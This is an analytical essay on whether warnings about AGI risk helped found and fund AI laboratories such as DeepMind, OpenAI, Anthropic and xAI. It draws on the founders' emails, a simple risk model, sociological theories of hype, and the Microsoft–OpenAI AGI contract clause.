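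So people who feared AGI gave DeepMind an audience and some of its first money. This doesn't show that the founders built AGI because they feared it, and Torres quotes no pitch or letter in which Hassabis or Legg gives the danger as a reason for starting the company. Part of the influence also seems to predate the warnings. Torres traces Legg's connection with Yudkowsky to a mailing list that Yudkowsky created in 2001, whose stated topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the moment when AI begins to redesign itself. A list with that aim was promoting AGI, whatever Yudkowsky later thought of it. Legg may have taken from it mainly the belief that AGI was possible.

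The best-known testimony to Yudkowsky's influence comes from Altman, who wrote on Twitter on 3 February 2023 that in his opinion Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman credited him with getting "many of us" interested in AGI and with helping DeepMind find money when respectable people hardly discussed the subject. He also called Yudkowsky critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

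Altman's statement about why OpenAI exists deserves some weight because he co-founded the company, though probably less than critics give it. He was answering a man who blamed him for endangering humanity, and even Torres thinks he was partly trolling. The same month, February 2023, he texted Elon Musk, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you", in messages that came out before the trial and were reported by Fortune (2026). Both remarks can be true, because a company can depend on several people, but neither is a careful estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

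### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and sued it in 2024, accusing his co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying its non-profit purpose. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that this left open whether OpenAI had acted lawfully. Musk said he would appeal. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports an appeal by his company xAI against OpenAI, but that is a separate case about trade secrets.

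The lawsuit will remain useful to historians mainly for the correspondence it made public, which records what the founders told each other before they knew how things would turn out. But this correspondence is only a selection. Each side wanted to make the other look bad, and OpenAI published some of the emails itself to show that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company.

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on LessWrong, opens with a message from Altman to Musk dated 25 May 2015. Altman had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he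 then ran, with a non-profit holding the technology on behalf of the world.

This is about as close to the legitimation argument as a private email is likely to come. It includes the claim of inevitability and the conclusion, but not the danger. Altman had described that on his blog the same year, writing that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In June he added the claim to be careful, telling Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

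The public version was milder. OpenAI's founding statement of December 2015, which the AI Now Institute quotes, set the benefits of human-level AI beside the damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly". Musk thought the opening paragraphs mattered most because the press would quote them, and that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented researchers. In the drafts they exchanged that week, he and Altman wrote about benefiting humanity and keeping AI out of the hands of a few, but didn't mention catastrophe. This counts against the marketing argument, because the announcement was the obvious place for the founders to use fear to sell the company.

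The founders also feared more than one thing. Musk's emails are mostly about who would control AI. He wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its philosophy was one mind ruling the world. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote that its goal was to make the future good and avoid "an AGI dictatorship". Yudkowsky and Bostrom worried chiefly about an AI that nobody controls. The difference matters because sharing research widely helps prevent a monopoly but also gives dangerous tools to anyone with enough computers.

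On 2 January 2016, less than a month after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world, and linked to a blog post on the subject. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever accepted that openness could help an unscrupulous builder, and replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". Nobody in the exchange asked whether the objection also applied to founding OpenAI at all.

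A common reply to the legitimation argument is that fear was only one of the founders' motives, and the emails support this. Much of the correspondence concerns salaries, shares and control. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the role of chief executive in the 2017 negotiations over a for-profit company. Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they didn't understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They admitted that they had let the prospect of money in two or three years drive their own decisions.

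Mixed motives make it harder to say that the warnings caused OpenAI's founding, since rivalry and ambition might have been enough. They do less to weaken the claim that the warnings justified it. In January 2018 Brockman sent Musk a plan for a major expansion, with a massive data centre and 900 staff by the end of 2020. He called the moral high ground "our biggest tool", and under that heading he listed trying to remain a non-profit and putting more effort into safety, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He seems to have meant the warning, but he also treated a reputation for heeding it as something that would help OpenAI grow.

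Sutskever's own view of the technology suggests that similar laboratories would have appeared without any warnings. He wrote in July 2017 that, judging by history, "the right algorithms will be found" given enough hardware. OpenAI had about 600 graphics processors at the time and estimated that Google Brain, a research group with no founding story about extinction, had around 100,000. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, that same summer, but Google did not turn it into ChatGPT. Cheap hardware makes it likely that somebody will build capable AI, but doesn't determine who does it, how soon, or whether they aim at AGI or at better search results.

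### The next founder's careless rival

A laboratory founded to keep a careless rival from being first can become the careless rival in the next founder's account. Altman wanted someone other than Google to be first. Amodei and several colleagues then left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

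Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety", published in March 2023, gives a reason to found a laboratory that OpenAI's early emails lack. Some safety problems may show up only in the most capable systems, so researchers need such systems to study them, and somebody has to pay to build them. Under this argument, Anthropic doesn't have to be first, as long as it stays close to the front and shares what it learns about safety, which could make its rivals less dangerous as well. This is a better argument than "someone other than Google", but the statement appeared two years after the company began, so it is weaker evidence of why the founders left OpenAI than private emails from 2020 or 2021 would be.

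In 2023, Musk again warned about AI and founded a laboratory. In February he replied to a message from Altman, writing that "the fate of civilization is at stake". In March he signed the open letter asking laboratories to pause. According to OpenAI's timeline, he started xAI, a competitor, that same month. He announced it in July.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI cannot each be more careful than the other two, so at least some of their founders are wrong about how their laboratory compares. The argument for founding a more careful laboratory also has no obvious stopping point. If doubts about Google's caution justified founding OpenAI, and doubts about OpenAI's justified founding Anthropic, a similarly confident engineer at Anthropic could use the same argument to found another.

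### When a careful newcomer lowers the risk

In a 2017 post called "OpenAI Makes Humanity Less Safe", the writer Ben Hoffman argued that donors worried about AI had paid to have the problem solved, and that OpenAI was using their money to make it worse. It was hiring top researchers to advance AI and publishing the results, which added a competitor to the field and helped the existing ones. Hoffman shared the fear of superintelligence, but he disputed the four-step argument's premise that a careful newcomer makes the world safer.

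A small model shows what the answer depends on. It is an illustration only, which no source proposes, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that somebody will certainly build AGI. If one of the existing rivals gets there first, the risk of catastrophe is *o*. If the careful entrant does, the risk is *c*. The entrant's chance of being first is *s*, and its arrival adds *k* to the rivals' risk, because they start to hurry or because they use its discoveries. Without the entrant, total risk is just *o*. With it, total risk is

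*sc* + (1 − *s*)(*o* + *k*),

which is lower than *o* only if

*k*(1 − *s*) < *s*(*o* − *c*).

The left-hand side is the harm the entrant does by making its rivals more dangerous in the cases where it loses, and the right-hand side is the benefit of it sometimes winning.

If *o* is 20%, *c* is 10% and *s* is 0.3, entry lowers the risk as long as *k* stays below about 4.3 percentage points. If *k* is 2 points, the total falls from 20% to 18.4%. If *k* is 6 points, it rises to 21.2%, even though the entrant is as careful as before. Founders tend to argue about their own virtue, which affects the difference between *o* and *c*, but Hoffman's objection was mainly about how other people react, which determines *k*.

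The margin shrinks quickly if the entrant is overconfident about its own safety. If its true risk is 18% because competition has weakened its good intentions, the limit on *k* drops to about 0.9 points. The assumption that AGI is certain matters even more. Suppose there was only an 80% chance that anyone would build AGI without the entrant, and that the entrant makes it certain. The risk is then 16% without the entrant and 17% with it, even if *k* is zero. The case for entry can therefore depend on the claim that AGI is inevitable, which the founders rarely examine at greater length than Altman did in his email.

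Nobody knows the real values, but the founders' letters contain hints about some of them. On the chance of being first, Musk wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He thought Tesla offered the only path to becoming a counterweight to Google, and that even then the chance was small, though not zero. If *s* is close to zero, so is the benefit of entry. But Musk wanted OpenAI to join Tesla, which gave him a reason to sound gloomy, and OpenAI's later success suggests he was too pessimistic.

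On *k*, Sutskever mentioned in his July 2017 update that DeepMind had directly used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated bodies parkour. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned Musk in January 2018 that by publishing without being able to compete, OpenAI "might in fact be making things worse", since Google could copy any advance at scale. He was talking about OpenAI's chances against Google, and he too was recommending that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla. But he described the same mechanism that Hoffman had described nine months earlier.

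Altman later argued that *k* could be negative. In a 1 October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which Willison (2026) quotes from the trial exhibits, he defended a release by saying it would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money. That argument could belong to a plan for reducing risk or a plan for beating competitors. ChatGPT came out two months later, and new competitors such as xAI still raised billions.

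The main defence of the laboratories is that their safety work has lowered the risk. Achiam (2023), a researcher at OpenAI, called Altman's record on safety "far from perfect" but far better than the next most likely outcomes. He disclosed that he stood to gain financially from the company's success. He also wrote that in 2019 he had strongly opposed commercialising its work, so he did not start out as an apologist. He is right to compare Altman with whoever would otherwise have led the field, but he makes that comparison as an employee of Altman's company.

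Even real safety work can be hard to score. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human judgements of which behaviour is better, which they presented partly as a way to get systems to pursue goals that people cannot easily write down. The method has made language models more obedient and less offensive. It also turned them into products that hundreds of millions of people want to use, which drew in more money and competitors. In the model's terms, the method lowered both *o* and *c* and raised *k*. Which effect was larger is a matter of judgement, and most of the people best placed to judge it work at the laboratories.

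### The "own goal"

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who loudly warned that AGI was near wanted to slow AI down, but sped it up by overselling it. He says their warnings gave companies free publicity, helped make those companies rich, and persuaded the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He describes the road as mostly "paved with good intentions" and does not accuse the people who gave the warnings of lying.

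Marcus describes a different mechanism from the one in Altman's email, where a founder hears the warning and decides to build more carefully. In Marcus's account, investors and officials hear the warning, ignore the danger and remember only that the technology is powerful. This can happen even if the founders don't believe the warning themselves. It could explain why companies whose leaders talked about extinction kept raising money, but Marcus offers little evidence for this. He relies on an essay by Casey Mock, a few posts and his own sense of the debate, and says only that officials' eagerness came "perhaps in part" from the hype. Investors had other reasons to think that language models were valuable, including the number of people paying to use them.

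Marcus also ties his own-goal argument to his belief that the forecasts of imminent AGI were badly wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on that belief. A warning that a technology is immensely powerful can attract people who want the power whether or not the warning is true, and the laboratories would be no safer if it were true. Readers who think AGI is close can therefore accept the argument while rejecting everything Marcus says about the technology, as many people who worry about AI risk already do.

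Torres goes further still, arguing in Salon that without the doomers there would probably be no race to build AGI. The article's evidence supports a more modest claim that Torres also makes, that without the Singularity Summit DeepMind might not have got off the ground, "or at least not when it did". A delay of two or three years would matter, but it is not the same as having no race. Torres also counts a mixed group of people as doomers. Yudkowsky wants AGI research stopped, Tallinn has funded both warnings and laboratories, and Altman runs a company. Evidence that some of them sped up AI does not show that the warnings did.

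The AI Now Institute has a similar problem when it asserts that those most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. It cites one news article, about Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks did speed the industry along. But he did most of that research long before he began warning the public in 2023, so his warnings cannot have caused that acceleration.

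### What could settle the counterfactual

The dispute is about what would have happened to the money and the people if nobody had warned of catastrophe. The emails offer some evidence about the people. Sutskever came to OpenAI from Google. Brockman reported in February 2016 that Facebook had offered another member of the founding team about $1.25 million a year, and that Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI was trying to hire, was earning $165,000 plus $600,000 a year in stock at Google. Most of these researchers would have worked on AI anyway, for a large company. The warning may have gathered them in one place and persuaded some of them to accept less pay. One could test this by examining what they wrote to friends and former employers when they moved, and comparing those who cited safety with those who did not.

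The notes that Thiel and Tallinn made when they invested in DeepMind, and the names of investors who turned it down, would help show how much the Singularity Summit mattered to its funding. If other investors were about to say yes, the Summit mattered little. OpenAI's early funding depended mostly on Musk, who according to PBS put in about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017. His emails suggest that he would have had little reason to contribute without his fear of DeepMind. Later investment seems to have depended less on such fears. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. That year, Microsoft's chief technology officer wrote in an internal email, since published in an antitrust case against Google, that he was very worried about how far the company had fallen behind Google in AI. Microsoft would have had that motive even if nobody had talked about extinction.

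The best evidence on *k* would be internal budgets, hiring plans and release schedules from Google and Facebook for the months before and after both December 2015 and the release of ChatGPT. These would show whether a new competitor made them move faster or cut their safety checks. The public record gives only a hint. Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but mostly kept it from the public. It opened its chatbot Bard to users in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. Google could already build such a system, so OpenAI seems mainly to have affected when Google released one.

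## How promises of AGI draw investment

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI had almost nothing to sell, so Microsoft was paying for the promise of AGI. Under the deal's terms, Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology, and with them much of what it had paid for, if OpenAI ever built AGI. Fear of falling behind Google may explain the investment, but it does not explain why Microsoft accepted those terms. Sociologists have studied how promises attract money since well before the AI boom, mostly in less dramatic fields.

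### How a promise becomes an obligation

Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, two Dutch scholars of technology, described what they called a promise-requirement cycle. One of their cases, in *The Rise of Membrane Technology* (1998), is research on synthetic membranes, thin filters that separate one substance from another, such as salt from water. Researchers began to promise that "membrane technology" was a single field with large markets, and the Dutch government set up a programme to fund it. The cycle runs like this:

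1. Somebody promises that a technology will do something valuable and offers to develop it.
2. Companies and ministries accept the promise. They needn't believe all of it, but they put it on a shared agenda and set money aside.
3. The agenda becomes a requirement. Researchers who took the money have to deliver, and firms that stayed out have to explain why.
4. Partial results support a new promise, often a larger one, and the cycle starts again.

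Van Lente and Rip also applied the idea to Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. Chipmakers began to plan around this rate, and from the 1990s the industry published roadmaps of what each supplier had to achieve by when. A chipmaker that privately doubted the doubling would continue could still have to keep up, because it expected its rivals to.

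OpenAI's dealings with its investors follow the same steps. In July 2019 it announced that its increasingly powerful technologies required "a lot of capital for computational power" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft accepted the promise, and both companies took on obligations. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had contracted to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business (OpenAI, 2025). Four months later it added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon, according to GeekWire. OpenAI has to get that $388 billion from customers or new investors, and a convincing account of the future helps it attract both.

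Progress under Moore's law can be measured by counting the components on a chip, but there is no agreed test for AGI, so the contracts specify inputs instead. OpenAI, for example, has promised Amazon that it will use 2 gigawatts' worth of Amazon's Trainium chips, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. It could meet every such requirement without getting any closer to AGI.

### Investing when nobody can calculate the outcome

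An investor in a new kind of technology has no record of similar cases to judge it by, whereas an insurer can price a fire policy using the history of thousands of similar houses. The German sociologist Jens Beckert argues in *Imagined Futures* (2016) that people in the investor's position rely on "fictional expectations", pictures of the future that they treat as if they were going to come true. He calls them fictional because nobody can yet know whether they will come true, not because they are false. A shared picture lets an investor choose between projects, defend the choice to colleagues, and guess what other investors will do.

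OpenAI's early terms show why investors can't reliably calculate what a stake in AGI is worth. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Suppose a hypothetical $1 billion stake will return either the full $100 billion or nothing. Ignoring the years of waiting, the stake breaks even on average if the chance of success is 1%. At 3% its expected value is $3 billion, and at 0.3% it is $300 million. An analyst has no past AGI projects from which to tell 3% from 0.3%, so the decision to invest depends on whatever makes the higher number feel right.

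OpenAI told investors on its website that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. This fits Beckert's theory, because OpenAI was in effect telling investors that their usual calculations don't apply.

The theory explains why investors need a story but not why they prefer one story to another. Backers of nuclear fusion also promise to transform civilisation, but fusion has attracted far less private money than AI. Part of the difference must be that people could try ChatGPT for themselves.

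### Deep hype and its nine uncertainties

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, builds on Beckert to explain why enthusiasm for AGI has lasted so long. He says ordinary hype gathers around a product or breakthrough, makes people afraid of missing out and often ends in disappointment. Deep hype promises a new stage of civilisation at some indefinite time, which makes its promises "nearly impossible to verify in the present". He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain it, of which the first four in the table concern the technology itself and the other five concern its consequences.

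| Uncertainty | What nobody knows | An example he gives |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | What AGI is | Most papers on AGI leave "general purpose" undefined |
| Application | What people would use it for | Demis Hassabis mentions curing diseases, finding new energy sources and colonising the galaxy |
| Temporal | When it will arrive | Shane Legg in 2011 gave a 50% chance by 2028 |
| Value | How it would make money | AGI has no settled business model |
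| Governance | Who should control it | Sam Altman asks for rules, and Marc Andreessen opposes them |
| Economic | What happens to jobs and prices | Altman expects many goods to become dramatically cheaper |
| Geopolitical | Which country would gain | Military analysts warn of an arms race between the United States and China |
| Existential | Whether humanity would flourish or die out | Ben Goertzel hopes people will upload their minds, and Nick Bostrom fears extinction |
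| Ethical | What people today owe the future | Andreessen calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" |

On this account, vagueness is useful because it lets people who want different things back the same project. It also helps a project survive failure, because the promoters of a general technology can change what they promise, whereas a narrowly defined one such as insulin either works or doesn't.

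Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies and expect most of them to fail, are well placed to profit from promises of AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that they encourage founders to overpromise. They don't have to wait for AGI, because they gain as soon as a later investor values the company more highly. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in April 2025, and by February 2026 new investors valued it at $730 billion, not counting the money they were adding. Someone who bought at the lower price had more than doubled their money on paper in under a year.

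The weak part of the theory is its claim about time. Belsunces Gonçalves writes of an "ever-receding technological horizon", yet the deadlines he cites are fairly close. Legg's date of 2028 hasn't receded since he gave it in 2011, and it is now about two years away. Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Even Altman's "few thousand days" to superintelligence, counted from September 2024, end in 2030 if he meant two thousand and in 2032 if he meant three. The lack of a definition is a bigger obstacle to checking these promises, because people may disagree in 2028 about whether Legg was right.

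Belsunces Gonçalves also counts opposite observations as support for his theory. In his account, founders create urgency when they say AGI is near and postpone disappointment when they say it is far off, and both hopeful and frightening forecasts attract money. It is hard to see what investor behavior would count against the theory. He adds that AGI forecasts often shift with funding cycles. This could be checked by comparing the dates of forecasts and funding rounds, but he doesn't do so.

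His account of 2023 puts two events in the wrong order. He says the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause six days after Altman testified to the US Senate on 16 May, even though he dates the letter to 22 March, nearly eight weeks before the testimony. He uses the two events to show technology leaders exploiting uncertainty to shape regulation. But the senators Altman addressed had already heard a public demand that companies like his stop training larger models, which makes it less clear who was setting the agenda.

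A stricter version of the theory, in which investors are drawn to vagueness, would be testable. Precise forecasts should then attract less money than vague ones, and investors should resist attempts to define AGI.

### A forecast with a fund attached

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", an essay of about 165 pages with an unusually precise forecast. He had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems more capable than people until the company dismissed him that spring. He argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", that a single computing cluster could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, and that the American government would eventually take charge of AGI development. He also warned that people might lose control of superintelligence and that China might steal it.

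An investment fund of the same name followed, with early backers including Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. Those figures are more than a year old and may be quite different now, since the fund trades shares in a fast-moving industry.

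Aschenbrenner was already talking about the fund and its first backers when the essay came out. Those backers knew him and may not have needed the essay to persuade them, though it probably helped attract later investors. To separate its effect from that of his reputation and the fund's early returns, we would need to know when each investor committed and what they had read by then.

The returns don't show that he was right about AGI either. The fund bought shares in companies that supply chips, electricity and data centres, which rise when other people spend heavily on AI, whatever their reasons. He could be wrong about 2027 and still make his clients a lot of money. But the case is evidence against the idea that investors prefer vague timelines, since he named a year, backed it with graphs and raised over a billion dollars.

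### The AGI clause

The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI shows how an undefined AGI affected investors. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once AGI arrived. According to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, the purpose was to keep Microsoft from misusing AGI, which fits the founders' fear that one company might control it.

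The charter's wording is a poor trigger for a contract. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* raises the problem of measuring whether a system outperforms people at most valuable work before employers have deployed it, or when laws and ethical worries slow its use. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, that observers saw this as possible leverage over Microsoft, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

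In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft secretly agreed to define AGI by a profit figure. The Information, a technology news site, described the agreement in December 2024 from documents that OpenAI had given to investors. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

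Many people retold Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI as a rule that AGI arrives when OpenAI makes $100 billion. heise online writes that a model has to generate the profit, and Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* treats the figure as annual. The original wording sets a total and requires only that OpenAI's systems be able to earn it. OpenAI could therefore have declared AGI while still losing money if somebody accepted its profit forecast, and any dispute would have been about its business plan rather than the intelligence of its systems.

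Thurrott calls the definition "patently ludicrous". It is ludicrous as an account of intelligence, but it makes sense as a guarantee to an investor, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay what it owed. That seemed remote in 2024, when OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion on revenue of roughly $4 billion, and Thurrott concluded that the partnership would last "basically forever".

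In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last until 2032, even if AGI came sooner. A verified declaration would still end OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft and Azure's exclusive rights to OpenAI's API. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

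The heads of OpenAI and Microsoft had by then criticized the concept of AGI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had dismissed claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term". OpenAI had also written in March 2025 that it no longer expected one decisive moment, but a series of increasingly useful systems. Yet the new contract depended on such a moment, and the companies did not publish the panel's criteria or name its members.

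In February 2026, *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*, by Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes, reported that AGI might become a condition in another contract, citing three unnamed people involved in the talks. Under the final filing, Amazon must pay the last $35 billion if OpenAI reaches a certain milestone, but the public version redacts the milestone. GeekWire takes Altman to have ruled out AGI, because he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". Strictly, his statement rules out only deals that end when AGI is reached, not payments that fall due at that point.

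On the day of the Amazon announcement, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that their definition of AGI had not changed. The definition hardly mattered two months later, when OpenAI (2026) announced new terms on 27 April. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both take this to be the end of the AGI clause.

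For nearly seven years, an idea that nobody could define affected who could sell what to whom. This is the second of MacKenzie's grades of performativity, in which using an idea makes some difference, though there is no evidence that the clause brought AGI any nearer.

The history is also modest evidence against the claim that investors gain from vagueness. Microsoft tolerated the vague wording while AGI looked remote. As more money came to depend on it, the companies added a number, then a panel, and finally took AGI out of the payment terms. They may have had other reasons for the last step. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's wish to sell its products through Amazon prompted the talks, and the companies may have dropped the AGI clause as part of a larger trade.

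### The rival explanation, revenue

Investors may also be drawn by sales. Sales can't explain Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion in 2019, and they don't explain the $10 billion partnership of January 2023 very well, because OpenAI had not yet started charging for ChatGPT. But OpenAI had millions of new users by then, so Microsoft was no longer relying on a promise alone.

The later funding rounds differ in that OpenAI had substantial revenue. Companies like OpenAI usually report annualised revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) gives $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. The newest figure is less certain because *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) relies on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about it.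 In August, The Business Times had put the figure at over $40 billion. Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report in September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. OpenAI has not announced such a round.

| Date | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $300 billion | $6 billion (2024) | 50 |
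| March 2026 | $852 billion | over $20 billion (2025) | at most 43 |
| September 2026 | about $1.4 trillion (reported, not agreed) | near $70 billion (unnamed sources) | about 20 |

If the newest numbers are roughly right, OpenAI's revenue has grown faster than its valuation, and investors now pay less for each dollar of sales than they did in 2025. The valuation is about 20 times revenue if revenue is $70 billion. If revenue were $40 billion, it would be 35 times, which is still lower than in 2025. Twenty times revenue is high for most companies, but less remarkable for one whose sales have more than tripled within a year. An investor could pay that much while expecting only that businesses will keep buying better versions of the same products. However, these figures are for revenue, not profit, and don't include what OpenAI spends to earn it.

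The investors have changed as well. Belsunces Gonçalves treats venture capital as central, but Amazon put in $50 billion of the $110 billion that OpenAI raised in February 2026, and the chipmaker Nvidia put in $30 billion. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, provided the rest. Amazon and Nvidia supply the computing that OpenAI needs, so part of their investment returns to them as sales. OpenAI added $100 billion to its Amazon contract, twice what Amazon is investing. A supplier like this can profit from OpenAI's growth whether or not it believes in AGI.

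The same goes for capital spending, the money companies put into buildings and equipment. The Daily Star puts the 2026 total for Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle at more than $700 billion. Tom's Hardware, counting Amazon instead of Oracle, reports plans of about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised theirs. The $725 billion is about ten times OpenAI's reported revenue, so much of the spending must rest on demand that doesn't yet exist. But cloud companies need demand only for AI that people will pay for, which is a much smaller promise than AGI. Critics who attribute all this spending to talk of AGI are combining the two promises, and Nadella, for one, seems to believe only the smaller one.

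Safe Superintelligence is a cleaner test because it made the larger promise and had no sales. Ilya Sutskever co-founded it in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, and the company said it would sell nothing until it had built safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion within months, and press reports in April 2025 put its valuation at $32 billion. Revenue can't have been the reason, but Sutskever's record as a scientist was surely part of it, and few other founders could have raised so much on the same promise.

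The two explanations also depend on each other. Microsoft's 2019 investment, made on the promise of AGI, paid for computing used to develop the models behind ChatGPT, and ChatGPT brought in the revenue that now attracts investors. In this way, the promise of AGI helped create something different, a very valuable software company.

### Do companies sell fear?

According to the marketing argument, companies warn of catastrophe because threats, like promises, can draw money. Many of its supporters say companies also want to steer regulation away from what their products already do.

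*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) is mainly about regulation. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making. He begins with a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where American cigarette executives decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives do the reverse, drawing attention away from the harm their products cause now and towards a disaster they might cause later. He points out that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

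Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the pause letter of March 2023. Elon Musk and some other executives signed it, and none of them paused. Politicians were then discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, so talk of a distant danger was convenient. But the letter asked all laboratories to stop together, and someone can sincerely want that without being willing to stop alone. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign it. Kayser-Bril also says that Musk had used the trick before, when he promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system, to stop California's high-speed railway. California kept building the railway, whatever Musk intended.

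Kayser-Bril concedes that the executives probably never agreed on a plan. He thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked and "pushed ahead". This is more plausible than a conspiracy but harder to prove, because an executive who believes a warning and one who merely finds it useful would say the same things in public. Internal messages might show which executives believed the warnings, but he cites none.

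In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls AI companies' warnings "doom trolling". He is criticizing "When AI builds itself", a June 2026 publication by Anthropic about AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. He compares such warnings to a hypothetical report in which Ford fears that its pickup trucks may burst into flames but regrets that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people for the benefit of a few shareholders.

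The dilemma leaves out the founders' argument that careful people should build AGI before careless ones do. That argument may well be wrong, but people can sincerely believe it. Newport's argument therefore works better as a moral criticism than as evidence that the companies are pretending. One of his readers made a related objection, that fossil-fuel companies in the 1970s knew their product was dangerous and kept selling it. But those companies also kept quiet about the danger, so the comparison doesn't explain why AI companies talk about it.

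In another version of the argument, critics judge warnings of extinction by a standard from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that honest communication requires speakers to mean what they say. These critics point to conflicts of interest. Altman warns of AGI while running OpenAI, which exists to build it, and the company lobbied to weaken parts of the AI Act while publicly calling for regulation. A conflict of interest alone proves little, since an executive who calls AI perfectly safe has one too. The lobbying is better evidence because it lets us compare what the company said with what it did, but a company might sincerely want rules for dangerous future systems and none for its present products.

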